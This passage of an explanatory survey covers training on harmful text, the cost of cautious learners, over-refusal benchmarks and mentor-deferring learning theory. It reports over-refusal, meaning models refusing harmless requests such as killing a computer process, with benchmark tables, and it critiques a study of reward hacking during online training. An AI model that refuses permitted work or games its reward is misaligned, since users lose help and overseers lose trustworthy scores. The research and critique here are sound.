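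where p is the probability that the model gives to token x_i after the tokens before it. In the *masked* version, f is zero, so the model gets no training to predict risky tokens. In the *unlikelihood* version, f is log(1 − p), which penalises the model for expecting them. If the model gives an insult a probability of 50%, the penalty is 0.69, and at 1% it is only 0.01.

If "idiot" is marked as risky in the sentence "He called her an idiot, and the moderator banned him", the model isn't trained to write that word, but it still receives the word as input and has to predict what follows. It will predict the ban better if it has learned that "idiot" is an insult. The text after an insult thus provides some of the information about consequences that the robot's log lacks.

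Wang and colleagues continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on four billion tokens, about 5% of them from toxic Reddit posts. Compared with ordinary training on the same posts, both versions of SLUNG made the model's internal activity better at distinguishing toxic comments and its writing much less toxic. The unlikelihood version made the model somewhat worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, probably because it also penalised some normal language.

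In a second test, they fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and marked the authors' names as risky. After ordinary training, 34% of its answers contained a name and 28% were fully correct. With masking, only 4% contained a name but 21% were fully correct, so the model had still learned about people it rarely named. That is useful for a copyrighted text but worrying for a dangerous procedure, which a model could learn from the unmarked words around it. Rathi and Radford's results support this concern, since restoring the missing medical knowledge took about four times as much fine-tuning after removal as after masking.

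*Labels* go further by attaching a judgement to the harmful text. Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random places in harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later answers, a program compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker. Together with the rewritten texts, refusals and lessons, this method reduced compliance after the mathematics training from 20% to about 8%. When they used the marker only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. The marker's probability serves as a separate score for harm, like the cost column in a robot's log.

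Li, Tang and colleagues instead put a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after every passage of up to a few hundred tokens, and a stop signal after each unsafe one. The model learns to label its own output the same way. In the world of invented drugs, this cut harmful answers to 8% when the attacker supplied the first word and 2% after harmless fine-tuning, while accuracy on safe questions stayed at 75%. The model could presumably still work out the dangerous facts, but it stopped itself from stating them.

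They also tested the verdicts on real web text. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on them throughout caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for one trained on them only after pretraining. The advantage held for models of up to 4 billion parameters, though models that got the verdicts only after pretraining improved quickly with size. The protection depends on the developer's control over later training. If the developer mixes about 30 of its own examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and prompts the model to begin with a verdict, compliance after fine-tuning on harmful data is 7%, compared with almost 80% without these two measures.

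A rejected response in preference training also shows harm with a judgement attached, but that judgement only ranks it below the preferred response. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of similar refusals can backfire. Rejected responses are therefore most useful when the preferred response is clearly acceptable and differs from the rejected one in the relevant way.

### What to remove, describe or show

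The evidence for removing harmful material from training data is strongest for detailed technical knowledge that few users need, such as how to make a biological weapon. A model can't easily infer such details, and fine-tuning on harmless data doesn't restore them. Filtering single tokens keeps more of the surrounding text than removing whole documents. Removal is less suitable where the harmful fact follows from a useful one, as with a drug's side effects. In such cases, developers have to rely on the model's conduct and on checks outside the model.

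Fraud, blackmail and sabotage are mostly matters of conduct, and the experiments suggest that training data should describe them. The most successful texts in *Safety Pretraining* and in the work of Tice and colleagues mention the harmful act and give reasons against it. Filtering helped in one study and hurt in the other, and adding such texts helped more than filtering in both.

Toxic language is the best candidate for direct inclusion in training data, because a moderation model has to recognise real insults. Labelled or masked examples look like better choices than raw text. The 10% model of Li, Chen and colleagues was the more toxic one before treatment, which is a risk if the developer publishes the model and users can undo the treatment.

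Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and increasing model size may have opposing effects. Token filtering became more effective as models grew, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a label means. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that sufficiently large models tolerate junk text well and even extract useful information from it. This suggests that leaving in bad text may do little harm to a large model's abilities, but the paper didn't study how it affects the model's behaviour.

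Many documents contain more than one kind of harm. A news report about a poisoning may give the substance and the dose, then describe the victim's death and the trial. A token filter could remove the dose and keep the rest, so that the model reads about the crime and its consequences without learning how to commit it.

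## What does caution cost, and when should a learner ask?

A learner that avoids every action missing from its data loses reward when one of those actions is good. If the ramp is a safe shortcut worth +1, a robot that keeps using exit B, worth 0.80, loses 0.20 on every trip. After 10,000 trips it has lost 2,000, about as much as it would have lost by falling 185 times, and no one could detect the loss from its log.

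### Trying, refusing or asking

For a single trip, the robot needs to be about 98% sure of the ramp before trying it. Over many trips, one trial can pay for itself because the robot can use what it learns. Let p be the probability that the ramp is good and N the number of trips ahead. If engineers can repair the robot after a fall, a trial is worthwhile when

$$0.20\,pN > 10.80\,(1-p)$$

With p at 50%, that takes more than 54 trips. But if a fall destroys the robot, it also loses the 0.80 from every later trip. The condition becomes

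$$0.20\,pN > (10+0.80N)(1-p)$$

and unless p exceeds 80%, no number of trips is enough.

Asking avoids the fall in both cases. If a supervisor knows the answer and the question takes up time worth 0.50, asking is worthwhile when 0.20pN is more than 0.50. This requires more than 5 trips if p is 50%, and more than 25 if p is 10%.

Caution also doesn't help when every familiar action is bad, as in the log of the trainees who never waited at the junction. For a language model, the familiar cautious action is to refuse, and refusing can do harm. Suppose a child has just swallowed some tablets and a parent asks how many are dangerous. A model that refuses all questions about dangerous doses would withhold information the parent urgently needs.

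### Refusals of harmless requests

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request that looks risky, such as one asking how to kill a computer process. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent several benchmarks of such requests to six commercial models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed. The last column shows refusals of harmful requests.

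| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

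XSTest, from 2023, is now too easy to reveal differences between these models, but FalseReject, from 2025, still reveals them. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini refused more than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-5 mini is also a smaller model.

The table counts only the models' own refusals. For Opus 5, a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, so users would have been turned away on 23.6% of those requests. It also blocked another 34.6% of the HarmBench requests, for a total of 94.3%.

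Models can refuse harmless requests more often when the requests are spoken. *AOR-Bench* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of harmless audio queries on average and Qwen3-Omni 48.8%. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

Refusing more harmless requests doesn't reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them older, and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. On OR-Bench, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%. But in Jordan's smaller group, the two models that refused the most harmless requests also wrote the most refusals to harmful ones. Developers can therefore reduce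 both kinds of error, but making a given model stricter may still reduce harmful compliance while increasing refusals of harmless requests.

### Lookalikes are not unknowns

Over-refusal and the robot's caution both rule out useful actions, but over-refusal is not usually caused by a lack of data. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal to training on harmful requests that resemble harmless ones.

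They compared the gradients of different training examples, which determine how each example changes the model's weights. For a harmless lookalike x, let m be the log-probability of refusing minus that of helping. A small training step of size η on harmful requests changes m by about

$$\eta\,\langle g_{\text{refuse}}-g_{\text{help}},\;\bar g\rangle$$

where ḡ is the combined gradient from the harmful requests, and the other two are the gradients for teaching the model to refuse x or to help with it. Suppose ḡ has an inner product of 0.6 with g_refuse and 0.1 with g_help, and η is 0.1. Each step then raises m by 0.05, and twenty such steps multiply the odds of refusing x by 2.7. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ḡ did resemble g_refuse more than g_help. Clearly harmless requests had gradients with little similarity to the harmful ones.

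More ramp trips would make the robot less cautious, whereas more training on refusals of similar harmful requests can make over-refusal worse. A model may also refuse subjects that aren't rare. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote of being proud to be Jewish. Rathi and Radford's models are closer to the pessimistic robot, because they refused medical questions after developers removed medicine from their training data.

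As a remedy, Chen and colleagues train the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but remove any component of the updates that lies along the main directions of the refusal gradients. They also train the model to represent the two kinds of request differently. This requires labelled examples of both kinds, so someone must first judge which requests are harmless.

### Does conservative training make later learning safer?

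Developers often follow offline preference training with an online stage, in which the model writes new responses and learns from a reward model's scores. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a model that has stayed close to its reference model is a risky starting point for this stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, the setting that controls how closely the model stays to its reference model. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models.

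Their damage score measures *reward hacking*, in which a model earns higher scores without doing the task better. At each step, they divided the reward models' score and the true accuracy each by its starting value, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. They then added up the positive differences.

| β | Damage score | Disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
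| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a larger β makes the model's answers less varied, so that they concentrate where the reward models disagree. But the entropy of the model's predictions, their measure of variety, was between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three settings, and during online training it even rose slightly for the most conservative model. They also state in a proposition that entropy falls as β grows, but in the appendix's proof they derive that it rises.

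The damage scores are also weak evidence. Three numbers in random order would be increasing one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. β set the strength of the penalty in the online stage too, so the difference may not come from the offline training.

The score also ignores negative differences, and at the lowest β the difference fell to about −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide by about 0.0000001. The experiment gives developers a reason to test for reward hacking after the online stage, whatever β they used before it, but it doesn't show that conservative training causes the hacking. In robots, very low value estimates can disrupt later learning in a different way, and Cal-QL was designed to prevent that disruption.

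### Handing the decision to someone else

Learning online is especially dangerous when a mistake is permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a world with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. This is the same problem as the two warehouses, except that the learner loses all later reward the first time it tries the wrong action.

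Kosoy's learner can hand any decision to an advisor. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If not, it lets the advisor act, and it drops hypotheses that become too unlikely.

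The advisor must never enter a trap and must take a best action with a probability above some ε in every state. An advisor who used exit B on only 4% of trips could qualify, and the learner could still discover that B is the best exit. The learner therefore approaches the best possible result even if the advisor is mediocre. If the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is 10,000 times as long, the learner needs about ten times as many delegations, and the bound on its average loss per step falls to a tenth.

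The constants are large, however. With ten hypotheses, three actions and an ε of 0.1, the bound on the loss is below the largest possible loss only when the horizon exceeds about 30 million steps, even if we set an unspecified constant in the theorem to 1.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, replace the finite list with any countable set of world models that includes the true one. Their learner keeps the most probable models until their total probability reaches β, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when the mentor would do much better under a randomly drawn model, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

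They use the problem of the two warehouses as a source of safety. For any event E that has never happened, consider a model identical to the true world except that E makes all later rewards zero. The data can't count against this model before E happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic learner keeps it and avoids causing E. The probability that the learner ever causes E for the first time is at most

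$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Here w(μ) is the initial probability of the true world, and c_E is the initial probability of the altered model divided by w(μ). If w(μ) is one in a million and c_E is one in a thousand, keeping this risk below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹.

The designers don't need to describe E, or even recognise it, as long as E isn't too complex to compute. But the same argument applies to good events, so the learner would leave the first trip up a safe ramp to the mentor. The learner can still improve on the mentor's choices among actions the mentor sometimes takes. In one example, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 0.5, and the learner comes to choose the reward of 1 more than half the time.

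In the long run, the learner does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero, but there is no bound on the number of questions. If the probability fell as 1/t, for example, the learner would ask about 14 times in the first million steps and never stop asking. The method can be run in full only with very simple sets of models.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, don't rely on reasoning over world models, but they first prove that asking for help only rarely is not enough in general. Suppose a learner faces a million decisions of 10,000 equally common kinds, each with two possible actions, and learning the right action for one kind doesn't help with the others. If it asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds and makes about 450,000 wrong decisions.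 Even if each wrong decision has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe in all million decisions is about 0.001%.

They therefore assume *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, with the added risk at most proportional to the distance between them. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their algorithm uses an ordinary learner to propose an action, and asks the mentor unless the mentor has already recommended that action in a similar situation. As the number of decisions T grows, the total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own goes to zero.

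Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this guarantee to reward in worlds with irreversible moves. The learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, without a promise of exceeding it. The number of questions grows at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the formula gives the following shares of decisions on which the learner asks.

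| Features | One million decisions | One trillion decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 18% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 53% | 28% |
| 100 | 93% | 87% |

Questions become rarer, but for a robot with a hundred sensor readings, this guarantee would hardly reduce the supervisor's work. Plaut and colleagues call the rate "only barely sublinear" when n is large. Even a low rate can be too high for a language model. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day and asks in 0.1% of them, people have to answer 100,000 questions a day.

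### Noticing the case and knowing the answer

The 2025 algorithm also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a spot of 3.1 millimetres would have to count as very different from one of 3 millimetres. A rule based on distance could also lead to over-refusal, because it could treat a harmless request as familiar when it resembles many that the model has learned to refuse, and then refuse it without asking.

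A learner can also act skilfully in an unfamiliar situation without noticing that it is unfamiliar. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the coin is always at the far right during training. When testers move it, trained agents still run to the right and ignore it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) uses this game to study whether asking an expert can prevent such failures. To ask in time, the agent has to notice that the coin's position is unusual, although its training gave it no reason to track the coin. In the benchmark from *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), the agent trains without the expert, so it has to decide when to ask without any experience of the expert's help.

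How much the mentor needs to know depends on what the learner asks for. In all three theories, the mentor demonstrates an action, so a supervisor who takes exit B doesn't need to know anything about the ramp. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognise a plan that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. But the robot can't learn from a demonstration of exit B whether the ramp is a good shortcut, so it has to ask for a judgement to find out.

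Judgements need to be very accurate when mistakes are serious. Suppose the ramp is equally likely to be good or bad, and the supervisor always approves a good ramp but wrongly approves 5% of bad ones. An approved ramp then has about a 95% chance of being good, which is below the 98% needed for a single trip. To meet that threshold, the supervisor can wrongly approve at most one bad ramp in 54.

The robot also has to ask while it can still stop before the shelf and wait safely for an answer.

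Existing data could reduce the number of questions a learner needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues start their learner with no data and expect that an initial offline dataset could greatly improve their bounds. The warehouse log already shows what drivers do at exits A and B, so the supervisor could spend their time on questions about the ramp.
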